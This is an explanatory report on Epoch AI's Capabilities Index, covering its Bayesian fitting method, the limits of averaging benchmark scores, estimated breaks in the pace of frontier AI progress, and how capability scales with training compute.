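To calculate how probable a score is, the method needs an assumption about noise. Epoch AI uses the beta distribution, a flexible family of curves that covers the range between 0 and 1. If μ is the expected score, then:

standard deviation = 2 × σ_b × √(μ × (1 − μ))

Here σ_b is a noise level, unrelated to the logistic function. Each benchmark has its own because some tests give more erratic results than others. The standard deviation equals σ_b at an expected score of 50 percent. If σ_b is 10 percentage points, the standard deviation falls to 4.4 points at an expected score of 95 percent and to 2 points at 99 percent. The spread narrows because a model expected to score 99 percent has little room to do better and seldom does much worse.

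The assumption affects how much each score counts. In a least-squares fit, a five-point miss counts the same anywhere on the curve. Under the beta distribution with σ_b at 10 points, a five-point miss is only half a standard deviation when the expected score is 50 percent, but about one and a half when it is 97 percent. Small differences near the top of a test therefore have more influence than they would under least squares. Whether this is appropriate depends on the test, because a two-point gap near the ceiling may reflect either a real difference in ability or which model was better at reproducing errors in the answer key.

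Perfect scores cause a further difficulty. The beta distribution can't produce exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI changes any score below 0.001 to 0.001 and any score above 0.999 to 0.999 before fitting. The choice of limits matters because the logistic curve is so flat near its ends that small differences in score correspond to large differences in capability. With a slope of 0.21, like that of ARC-AGI, an expected score of 99 percent corresponds to a capability 22 ECI points above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.9 percent corresponds to 33 points above. A model that answers every question correctly could be at either level or well beyond both. Its scores on other benchmarks reduce the effect of the limits but evidently don't remove it, since Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, reports that the choice still affects the index.

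Epoch AI's rule for admitting models provides some protection by requiring at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent, the range in which a score measures capability reasonably well. The 2025 paper had accepted any four scores. A model that qualifies keeps all of its scores, including those near 0 and 100 percent. Under the rule, a future model that scored above 90 percent on every benchmark would have no ECI until someone built harder benchmarks and ran it on them.

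The priors for capability and difficulty are very wide. On the scale that Epoch AI uses for the calculation, every value from −50 to 50 has equal prior probability, while a model's score on a benchmark with a typical slope rises from 20 to 80 percent over less than 3 units. In practice, the scores therefore determine where each model and benchmark falls on the scale. The penalty in the 2025 paper, by contrast, works like a prior that favours small values.

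Slopes and noise levels have hierarchical priors. For slopes, this means the fit uses all the benchmarks to estimate the typical slope and how much slopes vary, then uses those estimates to inform each benchmark's slope. A benchmark with dozens of scores gets a slope that depends almost entirely on its own data, while one with only a few scores gets a slope closer to the typical value, which prevents a couple of odd results from producing an absurdly steep or shallow curve. Before any data are included, the central estimate of the spread puts about two-thirds of slopes between 0.6 and 1.65 times the typical one.

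No formula gives the resulting distribution, so a computer draws thousands of samples from it. Each sample is a complete set of capabilities, difficulties, slopes and noise levels that is reasonably consistent with the scores. The numbers within a sample are strongly correlated, because a stronger model facing a harder test gets the same score as a weaker model facing an easier one. Epoch AI runs a short pilot to estimate these correlations, which makes the main run much faster without changing its results.

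The zero and the unit still require a convention. During the calculation, Epoch AI makes the difficulties add up to zero and sets the typical slope (the geometric mean) to 1. Afterwards it rescales each draw separately:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

C_Sonnet and C_GPT-5 are the capabilities of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 in that draw. These two models therefore always score exactly 130 and 150, even though Epoch AI knows their capabilities no more precisely than those of any other well-tested model. Their uncertainty is transferred to the other models' scores. If the fit overestimates the gap between the two anchors by 5 percent and gets everything else right, a model that should be 40 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet will score about 2 points too low, and one that should be 80 points above will score about 4 points too low. An error in the anchor gap will therefore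 distort the best models' scores more as they move further beyond GPT-5.

Epoch AI reports the average of a model's draws as its ECI, along with a 90 percent credible interval that runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. If the statistical model and its priors are right, there is a 90 percent probability that the AI model's true position relative to the anchors lies in this interval. Each draw contains a capability for every AI model, so the probability that one model is more capable than another is the share of draws in which its capability is higher. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a 72 percent probability that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99 percent probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. A ranking would place Astra above both without showing that the first result is much less certain.

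All of these probabilities assume that the statistical model is right. They account for noisy scores and sparse data, but not for the possibility that the logistic curve has the wrong shape, that capability has more than one dimension, or that a different set of benchmarks would give a different answer. The real uncertainty must be larger than the intervals show, by an amount that can't be estimated from the fit.

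According to Bogaart and colleagues, the change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about 1 ECI point on average, and no leading model's score changed notably. ECI figures from before and after November 2026 are therefore close enough to use together for long-run trends. But a difference of a point or two between figures from different dates means very little, since the change of method or new data could account for it.

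### What benchmark averages leave out

Standard item response theory uses individual questions and records whether each test-taker got each one right. Ho and colleagues used only the average score on each benchmark, so a single number summarizes a model's results on the roughly 16,000 questions in MMLU. They did this because many benchmarks publish only averages. Requiring question-level results would have left far fewer benchmarks, covering too narrow a range of difficulty to build a long time series.

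Using benchmark averages loses information about what models can do. Two models that both score 50 percent on a benchmark may have solved the same half of the questions or different halves. One may have solved several of the hardest problems and made careless mistakes on easy ones. Averages also count every question in a benchmark equally, including those with faulty answer keys, whereas a fit to question-level data could give more weight to questions that are better evidence of ability.

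Using average scores also means fitting a single smooth curve to each benchmark, though some benchmarks may not follow one. Suppose half of a benchmark's questions are very easy and the other half very hard. As models improve, their scores will rise quickly to about 50 percent, stay there for a while, and then rise again. A logistic curve has no plateau in the middle, so the best fit will be a compromise with a shallow slope, and it will underestimate the differences between models on the plateau.

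Ho and colleagues point out that their method weights benchmarks inconsistently. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and entering them separately doubles its weight without adding any new data. Suppose a model's score on a programming test implies a capability of 3, and its score on a mathematics test implies a capability of 1. If the two tests are equally informative, the estimate will be about 2. If the programming test is split in half, two results imply 3 and one implies 1, so the estimate rises to about 2.3.

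The Bayesian version doesn't solve this problem, and it may make the results look more certain than they should, because it treats the two halves as independent evidence and narrows the credible interval. Fitting the model to individual questions would avoid the problem, since the same questions would enter the calculation however they were grouped.

When several benchmarks test nearly the same skill, that skill gets extra weight in the fit, much as if one benchmark had been split into several. The 38 benchmarks in the 2025 paper included four sets of mathematics problems and a larger group of older commonsense reasoning tests, each counted separately. A large, varied benchmark such as MMLU, which covers dozens of subjects, enters the fit as only one score per model, just as a short, narrow test does. Estimating a separate noise level for each benchmark helps a little, because a short, erratic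 test will tend to have a higher σ_b and so less influence, but it doesn't correct for overlap between tests.

Ho and colleagues see collecting question-level results from many good benchmarks as a promising next step. Until someone does this, the scale depends partly on how test makers happened to group their questions into benchmarks.

### Indices that average scores

A much simpler way to combine benchmarks is to average each model's scores on a chosen set of them, as the testing company Artificial Analysis does in its Intelligence Index. Anyone can check the arithmetic, the weight of each test is explicit, and a model's result doesn't change when someone tests a different model. But the result is still a kind of percentage, so it has the same problem as the percentages that go into it.

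The easy and hard tests from the earlier example show why. Suppose there are four successive models, starting with Model A, and capability rises by 2 units from each model to the next.

| | Easy test | Hard test | Average | Gain in average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 88% | 12% | 50 | |
| Model B | 98% | 50% | 74 | 24 |
| Third model | 99.8% | 88% | 94 | 20 |
| Fourth model | almost 100% | 98% | 99 | 5 |

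Capability rises at a constant rate, but the average benchmark score almost stops rising. Mixing tests of different difficulty delays this flattening only until models saturate the hardest test.

At that point the makers of the index have to rebuild it. Suppose they drop the easy test and add one that is 4 units harder than the hard test. The third model scores 88 percent on the hard test and 12 percent on the new one, so its average falls from 94 to 50, the same as Model A's earlier score, even though the third model has not changed. Scores from the old and new versions are therefore not comparable. Extending the new version backwards requires running the older models on the new test, where most of them will score close to zero.

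A stitched index can add the new test without being rebuilt. The third model is 2 units above the hard test and 2 units below the new one, so the new test is 4 units above the hard test on the existing scale. The easy test can stay in the data, where it still helps place weak models and does little harm to the estimates for strong ones. Old models keep roughly the same scores. Epoch AI's *Overview* of the ECI counts 41 benchmarks, and no model needs to take all of them.

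Elo ratings, which come from head-to-head contests, also have no maximum. In the best-known examples for AI, people vote for the better of two answers. Ho and colleagues note that this requires a steady supply of new votes, while a stitched index reuses existing results. These ratings also rank the models without estimating how difficult the tests are. Epoch AI explains that the ECI excludes them from its inputs because its formula needs scores between 0 and 1.

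## What do stitched indices show about the pace of progress?

To measure the pace of progress, researchers plot models' capability against their release dates and track the frontier, the models that were the most capable yet when they were released. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the frontier models released since the start of 2023 and found that capability rose by 0.55 raw units a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. They repeated the fit 100 times, leaving out randomly chosen benchmarks, and got a median of 0.54. On the ECI's scale, the same pace is about 13 points a year.

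The index's unit is arbitrary, so Epoch AI treats only changes in slope as informative. The rate of progress can still be used to convert gaps between models into time. In the 2025 data, the ten most capable models were within about 0.2 raw units of each other, which is equivalent to roughly four months of progress at the frontier.

On this scale, GPT-5 improved more on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3, contrary to the complaint that it improved less. In a second fit that included models from before 2023, Ho and colleagues scored GPT-3 at 1.01, GPT-4 at 1.62 and GPT-5 at 2.61, so the later jump is about 1.6 times the earlier one. They warn that scores for the oldest models rest on sparse data. Their GPT-3 score is also for a later, improved version of the model, which makes the jump to GPT-4 look smaller than it would from the original.

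### A break in spring 2024

A single straight line can hide a change of pace, so Ho and colleagues fitted two straight segments and estimated the date at which they join. The best fit put that date at April 2024. Frontier capability rose by 0.352 raw units a year before then and by 0.689 a year afterwards, which is 1.95 times as fast. They had decided to count only a doubling as an acceleration, so this result fell just short. Adding the older models lowered the overall pace to 0.42 units a year and gave a speed-up of about 1.7 times in mid-2024.

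Epoch AI ran much the same test on the ECI, using 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, only 17 of which had set a record. It tried 5,000 possible dates for the break, fitted the best pair of connected lines for each, and kept the date with the smallest total squared error. That date was 8 April 2024, with a pace of 8.3 ECI points a year before it and 15.5 after it. The raw-unit results convert to similar rates, about 8 and 16. Both analyses draw on Epoch AI's collection of benchmark scores, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

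A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so a fair comparison has to account for its extra adjustable numbers. Epoch AI used two standard measures, AIC and BIC, on which a closer fit lowers the score, each adjustable number raises it, and lower is better. The bent line scored 43.6 on AIC against 48.8 for the straight line, and 47.0 against 50.4 on BIC. That is moderate evidence for a break, but it may be a little overstated, because counting the break date as one ordinary adjustable number is probably too small a penalty for a search over so many dates.

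Resampling the data gave a sense of how precise the estimates are:

| | 90% range |
|---|---|
| Pace before the break | 6 to 11 ECI points a year |
| Pace after the break | 13 to 18 ECI points a year |
| Speed-up | 1.3 to 3.1 times |
| Date of the break | March 2023 to August 2024 |

The two ranges for pace do not overlap, so some speed-up seems fairly certain, but its size and date are much less so. Epoch AI compared the bent line only with a straight one, not with a smooth exponential curve, so the test couldn't distinguish a sudden change of pace from a gradual one.

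### How often does the method find a break that isn't there?

Nobody knows the true capabilities of real models, so we can't check whether a break detected in their progress is genuine. Ho and colleagues therefore tested their method on simulated data. They simulated several hundred models over a decade, with capabilities that rose steadily and, in some runs, sped up at a known date. They also simulated 30 benchmarks of steadily increasing difficulty. They generated scores for each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and kept only those not too close to 0 or 100 percent. They then fitted the index from these scores alone and looked for a break in the frontier.

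When noise was moderate and every model sped up, the method detected a doubling of the pace of progress within two to three months. Noise affected detection time more than any other factor. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long. Surprisingly, the size of the acceleration had little effect.

On average, the method falsely detected an acceleration in 38 percent of the runs that had none. The rate ranged from 14 to 54 percent, depending on the noise and the length of the record. When the acceleration can be dated to any point in the record, a few high scores near the end can easily look like a new trend.

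A positive result from such a test should therefore change people's minds only modestly. Someone who thought there was a 50 percent chance that progress had sped up should raise that to about 72 percent after a positive result, assuming the method never misses a real acceleration. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study.

Further evidence for the 2024 break is that other measures of progress sped up at about the same time and that there is an obvious candidate for the cause.

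### Reasoning models

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, five months after the estimated break and just outside the 90 percent range for the break's date. The mismatch may arise because the fit uses two connected segments, which can't represent a sudden jump. If the new models started well above the old trend and then improved faster, the best-fitting connected lines would bend before the jump.

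Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) allowed for this. It compared eight curves: a straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with at most one bend, and five curves that steepen over time. The steepest is a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

The researchers judged the curves by how well they predicted later data. They fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, measured its error on models from the following six months, added the next model, and repeated the process. This is a harder test than fitting past data, because an overly flexible curve tends to fit noise and then predict badly. They also prepared the data in four ways, and the main conclusions held in all of them. In one version, they drew a smooth path between successive records, because more frequent releases could otherwise look like faster progress.

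They applied the eight curves to four measures of capability:

| Measure | What it is based on | Best-predicting curve |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks, from March 2022 | Two separate lines |
| METR time horizon (logarithm) | The length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time | Two separate lines |
| Mathematics index | Individual questions from several mathematics benchmarks | Two separate lines |
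| WeirdML index | Unusual machine-learning tasks | One straight line |

On the first three measures, reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. But several of the steepening curves predicted almost as well, so as of April 2026 the data could not show whether progress had moved to a faster but steady pace or was still accelerating.

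WeirdML is the exception, and Epoch AI offers two explanations. The first is that developers have not focused their training on settings like WeirdML's, where a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The second is that the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a real break might not show up.

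If the first explanation is right, the speed-up partly reflects what developers chose to train for. The three measures that showed a speed-up lean heavily towards programming and mathematics, which are natural targets for reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers automatically. Epoch AI says progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. The three measures also overlap. For instance, FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME contribute to both the ECI and the mathematics index. The three breaks are therefore weaker evidence than breaks in three unrelated measures would be.

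"Reasoning" refers to several changes developers made within a few months of each other. They used more reinforcement learning, let models use more compute while answering, and had them write out long chains of steps. The timing of the break in the trend can't show which of these changes mattered most.

### Six points a year and fourteen

By September 2026 there were enough reasoning models to fit their trend separately with some confidence. Using ECI data from 1 September, Epoch AI fitted one line to 10 record-setting non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to 13 record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. The non-reasoning frontier rose by 6 points a year and the reasoning frontier by 14.

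When o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was already almost 5 points above the non-reasoning line, a lead equal to about nine months of progress at the older pace. The reasoning line's steeper slope then widened the gap much further. Extended to June 2026, the non-reasoning line reaches about 144, while the reasoning line is at 162. That 18-point difference is nearly as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, the two models that define the scale.

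The reasoning frontier also rose at a nearly constant rate. It gained 13.4 points in the eleven months from o1-mini to GPT-5 and 12.5 points in the ten months from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, or nearly 15 points a year in both periods. So the data up to that summer looked more like a single shift to a faster pace than like continuing acceleration.

The slower trend, for non-reasoning models, was uneven. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the next model to beat it, Claude 3 Opus, scored 126.5 almost a year later. GPT-4.5 reached 137.6 a year after that. The average gain of 6 points a year therefore combines a year of almost no progress with a year of 11 points. The pace may have already picked up in early 2024, before any reasoning model came out, as the April 2024 break suggests. Or GPT-4's score may be too high. Its 90 percent interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1, and OpenAI's June 2023 version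 of the same model scored only 121.9. A lower starting point would make the early pace faster and the contrast with reasoning models smaller.

Their different starting dates also help explain why this analysis gives 6 points a year for the earlier period, while the previous one gave 8. The September data begin in 2023, with GPT-4 as the first frontier model. The earlier data began in December 2021, so they included the rise up to GPT-4.

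### The forecast for autumn 2026

Epoch AI extended the reasoning line to the end of the year and projected an ECI of 168.0 for 12 November 2026, with a 90 percent prediction interval from 164.5 to 174.1. The frontier was below that line when Epoch made this projection. The line had reached 165 by the end of August, but no model released in July or August had beaten Claude Fable 5's 162.5.

The frontier soon caught up. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. In an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief*, dated 23 October, Mantell and Stewart reported 166 for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 sharing first place. The trend line was at 167 that week. On 9 November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, according to Bogaart and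 colleagues. That score is at the top of the projection's interval and 6 points above its middle, a gap equal to about five months of progress at the reasoning pace.

The projection and the new score aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI switched to its Bayesian method between them. The switch hardly affected the leading models' scores, but those scores have moved by two or three points between analyses. Fable 5.1 went from 164 in Lee's analysis to 166 in October, before the switch, and GPT-6 Astra went from 166 to 169 in November. If Fable 5.2's score were 3 points too high, matching Astra's rise, the corrected score would still be 3 points above the line, but comfortably inside the interval.

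The interval also describes where the next record-setting model should fall. About one such model in twenty should land above it by chance. Several models set records that autumn, so the chance that at least one would land near the top of the interval was considerably higher than one in twenty.

An older forecast, which extends the 2025 paper's pace of about 13 points a year from GPT-5, was also too low, at roughly 166 for November 2026. Ho and colleagues had also shown that a forecast made in September 2024 would have been too low because it would have relied on models that predated reasoning models. Straight-line extrapolation has so far tended to underestimate the frontier.

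It is not yet clear whether Fable 5.2 marks the start of a new acceleration. Bogaart and colleagues mention the possibility that AI systems are now speeding up AI research, but describe the model's score as "just one data point". In the tests on invented data, even a doubling of the pace that affected every model took two to three months to detect, so a break in November would be hard to confirm before early 2027. AI developers have an interest in detecting an acceleration sooner. OpenAI has its own version of the index, the "OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index". Mowshowitz (2026) covers it in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, directly after the company's assessment of threats from AI self-improvement.

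### The same period on a single benchmark

Tier 4, the hardest part of the FrontierMath problem set, went from nearly unsolved to saturated within a year. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* gives the scores of three models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the score of a fourth. The first three ECI scores below come from the September 2026 data, and the last comes from Lee's analysis.

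| Model | ECI | Tier 4 score | Percentage points gained per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | under 10% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | about 75% | more than 7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 88% | about 3.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 98% | about 3 |

The figures are only roughly comparable. OpenAI reported Astra's result itself, while Epoch AI tested the other three models. The two highest scores are also from a second version of the problem set.

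Tier 4 scores showed almost no progress until the end of 2025, then very rapid progress, then a slowdown. The frontier on the ECI rose at much the same pace throughout. The two measures differ most at the end of this period. Fable 5.2 scored 5 ECI points more than GPT-6 Astra in the same November fit, but it could have gained at most 2 percentage points on Tier 4. OpenAI also reported a score of 99.9 percent for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a newer test in the ARC-AGI series, so a better model could gain at most 0.1 percentage points on that test.

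The index includes FrontierMath, so it is not an independent check on these benchmarks. As models saturate older benchmarks, further gains on the index have to come from harder tests. Adding new benchmarks to the index may therefore have helped create the 2024 break.

### Could the faster pace be temporary?

Developers started scaling up reinforcement learning from a very low base, and some observers think the fast pace of progress will last only until they have used up that advantage. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute on pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, and 10 units on reinforcement learning.

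| Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Total | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 110 | |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 1.8 times |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,100 | 9.2 times |

The first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute less than doubles the total cost. The next multiplies it by more than five, and each one after that by nearly ten. If capability depends on the logarithm of reinforcement learning compute, progress will be fast while these increases add little to the total cost, and will slow once reinforcement learning compute can grow only as fast as the total budget. On this view, the 14 points a year include a one-time gain from the early increases.

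Compute estimates suggest that reinforcement learning used little compute relative to pretraining for only a short time. Epoch AI estimated that reinforcement learning for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, used about 10 percent as much compute as pretraining. For xAI's Grok 4, released that July, it estimated between 10 and 100 percent, with the upper figure coming from xAI's launch presentation.

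If the bonus had run out in mid-2025, progress should have slowed in the following year, but the frontier moved at nearly 15 points a year both before and after GPT-5, and the best score of November 2026 was above the trend. This is reasonable evidence against the predicted early slowdown, but it doesn't rule out the objection. xAI may have scaled reinforcement learning sooner than its rivals, who might have had easy increases left for another year or more. Developers may also have found better tasks to train on, which would have raised the pace regardless of how much compute they used. A better test would compare the pace before and after reinforcement learning came to dominate several developers' training budgets, but developers rarely publish those figures.

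The argument also depends on what has kept the pace up. Ho and colleagues note that progress could slow if training compute grows more slowly, and could speed up if AI systems contribute to research. A line fitted to release dates contains no information about either factor.

### Pace is not return on compute

A pace of 14 points a year is not a return of 14 points for any particular amount of compute. If compute were the only source of progress, the two would be related by:

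points per year = points per tenfold increase in compute × tenfold increases per year

A faster pace can therefore come from higher returns, from faster growth in compute, or from both. Suppose the pace doubles from 7 points a year to 14. With invented figures, any of the following could lie behind it:

| | Points per tenfold increase | Tenfold increases per year | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
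| Before | 14 | 0.5 | 7 |
| Returns double | 28 | 0.5 | 14 |
| Returns stay the same | 14 | 1 | 14 |
| Returns halve | 7 | 2 | 14 |

In the last row, each doubling of compute adds less capability than the one before, but the frontier still speeds up because developers are doubling compute four times as often. A steady pace could also hide falling returns if spending grew fast enough to make up for them.

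Algorithmic progress also adds points, and the switch to reasoning models was partly algorithmic. The acceleration since 2024 is good evidence that the AI capabilities these benchmarks measure have not stalled. To find out how much each tenfold increase in compute contributed, researchers have to compare models trained with the same methods but different amounts of compute.

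## How much capability does a tenfold increase in training compute add?

Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which is 0.7 of a tenfold increase on a log scale. The frontier gained 0.55 raw units a year. Dividing this gain by the growth in compute gives about 0.8 units per tenfold increase, but that figure also includes gains from better algorithms and training data.

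Newer models usually use more training compute because developers spend more on each generation, and they also use newer methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) uses an estimate that training compute for notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. GPT-5 is one exception. OpenAI used less training compute for it than for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, because the company concentrated on post-training (the training after pretraining) and applied it to a smaller model. Comparing these two models doesn't isolate the effect of compute either, because the method changed too.

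Outsiders can't train frontier models just to vary the compute, but developers often release families of models in several sizes. The models in a family are made with the same algorithms and data, so most of the larger models' advantage must come from compute.

### The slope within a family

Ho and colleagues describe the relationship with a straight line:

C = k × ln(F) + b

C is the model's capability on the stitched index, F is its training compute in FLOP, and ln is the natural logarithm. The slope k sets how much capability rises with compute. The intercept b covers everything else that makes one model better than another at equal compute, including its algorithms and the quality of its data. Two members of a family share the same k and b, so b disappears when we subtract one capability from the other:

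C₂ − C₁ = k × ln(F₂ / F₁)

For a tenfold increase in compute, ln(F₂ / F₁) is about 2.303, so the gain is 2.303 × k. The researchers had enough data to estimate k for only three model families, all from Meta.

| Family | k | Raw units per tenfold increase | Raw units per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Average | 0.168 | 0.39 | 0.12 |

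A tenfold increase in training compute therefore adds about 0.39 raw units on average. That is a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, or about eight months of progress at the frontier's average pace. It is about half of the 0.8 units from the naive division.

The average is taken over only three slopes, each from a line through about four models, and the largest slope is two-thirds higher than the smallest. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result than of the other two, but they couldn't find a reason for its low slope and kept it because they had no strong grounds for leaving it out.

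### A check in ECI points

Meta trained the smallest and largest Llama 2 models, which have 7 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on the same data. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so the larger model took about ten times as much compute. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, the smaller model scores 98.4 on the ECI and the larger one 113.6, a gain of about 15 points.

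The same calculation works for the other two families, though it is slightly less tidy for the original LLaMA because Meta trained the larger models on 40 percent more text. The last two columns are calculated from model sizes and scores and are not published Epoch AI estimates.

| Family | ECI of smallest model | ECI of largest model | Increase in compute | ECI points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
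| LLaMA, 7B to 65B | 96.0 | 109.7 | 13 times | 12 |
| Llama 2, 7B to 70B | 98.4 | 113.6 | 10 times | 15 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 405B | 115.4 | 129.0 | 51 times | 8 |

The families rank in the same order as in the 2025 paper, with Llama 2 gaining the most per tenfold increase in training compute and Llama 3.1 the least. This agreement only weakly confirms the ranking, because both fits use mostly the same benchmark scores.

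The scores are also noisy. The 90 percent interval runs from 89.3 to 105.2 for the smallest Llama 2 model and from 106.0 to 117.5 for the largest. The gap between them is probably more certain than either score, because an error in linking the easy benchmarks to the hard ones would shift both scores together. Still, the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2 scores a point lower than the 13-billion one, although it was trained with more than twice the compute. A line fitted to all four models, instead of only the smallest and largest, gives nearly 13 points per tenfold increase in compute.

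Converting the paper's figures at 23 ECI points per raw unit gives smaller gains, about 11 points for Llama 2 and 9 for the average family. Part of the difference may come from how the two fits space weak models. Claude 2 and GPT-4 are 0.20 raw units apart in the paper and 6.7 points apart in the September data, or 33 points per unit. This is one noisy pair, but most of the Llama models are in that weaker range. The November 2026 change of method may have moved their scores again, since the small average shift reported then covered only models stronger than GPT-4.

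A tenfold increase in training compute within a family therefore seems to add around 10 ECI points, though the data don't support a much more precise estimate.

### Observational scaling laws

Other researchers had related composite scores to the logarithm of compute before Ho and colleagues did. Researchers call this approach an observational scaling law because it uses existing models, which avoids the expense of training new ones. In 2024, David Owen found that benchmark performance was moderately predictable from training compute. The same year, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto reduced many benchmark scores to a few principal components, which are composite scores chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. Within some model families, these composites rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

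That result is the main precedent for k, but later work gives some reason to doubt that one k can serve for all models. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) fits several abilities at once and gives each model family its own characteristics to account for differences in architecture and training. It concludes that skill-specific patterns, which vary between benchmarks and families, describe scaling better than a single aggregate law. If so, the spread from 0.12 to 0.20 may be partly real, and Llama 3.1 need not be an anomaly. An average of three families would then be of little use for predicting a fourth.

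*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) objects instead that these methods do not separate a model's size from its capability. In one experiment, a standard statistical analysis of benchmark scores found a single dominant factor that explained 72 percent of the variation the benchmarks shared. The number of parameters alone accounted for almost half of this factor's variation (an R² of 0.474), although the factor looked like general capability. A statistical model that treated size separately fitted the data better. It also predicted unseen results better than observational scaling laws on most of the tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems.

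Stitched indices are less exposed to this than methods that build compute into the scale, since Epoch AI fits the ECI using only benchmark scores. But a single index reflects whatever makes models do well across many benchmarks, and some of that may be closely tied to model size, such as the ability to memorize facts. The slope would then overstate the gains in skills that depend less on size.

### Estimates that pool all models

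Using families leaves out most of the data, so Ho and colleagues also fitted one line to every model with a compute estimate. This gave a k of 0.22, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.19 to 0.24, or about 0.51 raw units per tenfold increase in compute. The interval is narrow because the sample is large, but the estimate has a known bias: models with more compute tend to be newer, so it includes some of the benefit of better algorithms. The bias is milder than in the naive division at the start of this section because the sample includes many small models released alongside large ones.

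Adding the release date to the regression ought to remove the bias:

C = k × ln(F) + b × (years since the first model)

Here b is the yearly gain at fixed compute. The researchers estimated that b is 0.37 units and that compute needs fall 20-fold a year, which together imply a k of only about 0.12. So the pooled slope is about 0.51 units per tenfold increase when the regression omits the date and 0.28 when it includes the date, and the family average falls between them. When two causes rise together, a regression has little information to separate their effects, and a small change in the method can shift much of the estimated effect from one to the other.

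The version with dates also assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any one time. Anson Ho made this assumption in an earlier paper, and he calls it "clearly false" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). Parker Whitfill had argued that it could bias estimates in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than the earlier paper's estimate. The family method avoids this problem when it estimates k, because all the models in a family come from one developer at about the same time.

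*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) regresses the ECI on the logarithm of compute across models and finds a slope of roughly 6.5 points per unit of ln(F), or 15 points per tenfold increase in compute. This more recent pooled estimate is higher than most of the family figures, as one would expect from pooling.

The difference matters because they use the slope to judge whether AI systems could speed up AI research enough to keep progress accelerating without any growth in compute or staff. Under their assumptions, that would happen if a one-point rise in the ECI made AI research at least 1/6.5, or 15 percent, more productive. They roughly estimate the actual effect since early 2025 at 9 percent, below the threshold. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect on capability as doubling compute, so the slope they need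 is the gain from compute alone. With a slope of 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, the threshold would be about 23 percent, and self-sustaining acceleration would be further off than they calculate.

### Dividing a year of progress

Once k is known, subtracting k × ln(F) from a model's capability gives its b. Ho and colleagues did this with the average k of 0.168 for models at the frontier, and found that b rose by 0.297 units a year, which is how much capability would have improved if compute had stayed the same. The frontier's total gain was 0.55 units a year, which leaves about 0.25 for growth in compute. In ECI points, the frontier gained 13 a year, roughly 7 from better methods and 6 from more compute.

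At k = 0.168, the gain of 0.25 units requires compute to grow by a factor of e^(0.25 / 0.168), or about 4.5, a year. This agrees well with the independent estimates of annual compute growth, 4.1 and 5.

Dividing the gain at fixed compute by k and taking the exponential gives the yearly rate of algorithmic progress:

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

A more intuitive calculation gives the same number. With training methods held fixed, gaining 0.55 units in a year would take e^(0.55 / 0.168), or about 26, times as much compute. Developers increased compute only about 4.5-fold, so better methods must have supplied the remaining factor of about 6.

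The table repeats this calculation for the steepest and shallowest families, with the same growth in compute, to show how much the result depends on k.

| k | Compute multiplier needed for 0.55 units with a fixed recipe | Actual growth in compute | Left for algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (LLaMA 2) | 16 times | 4.5 times | 3.5 times |
| 0.168 (average) | 26 times | 4.5 times | 6 times |
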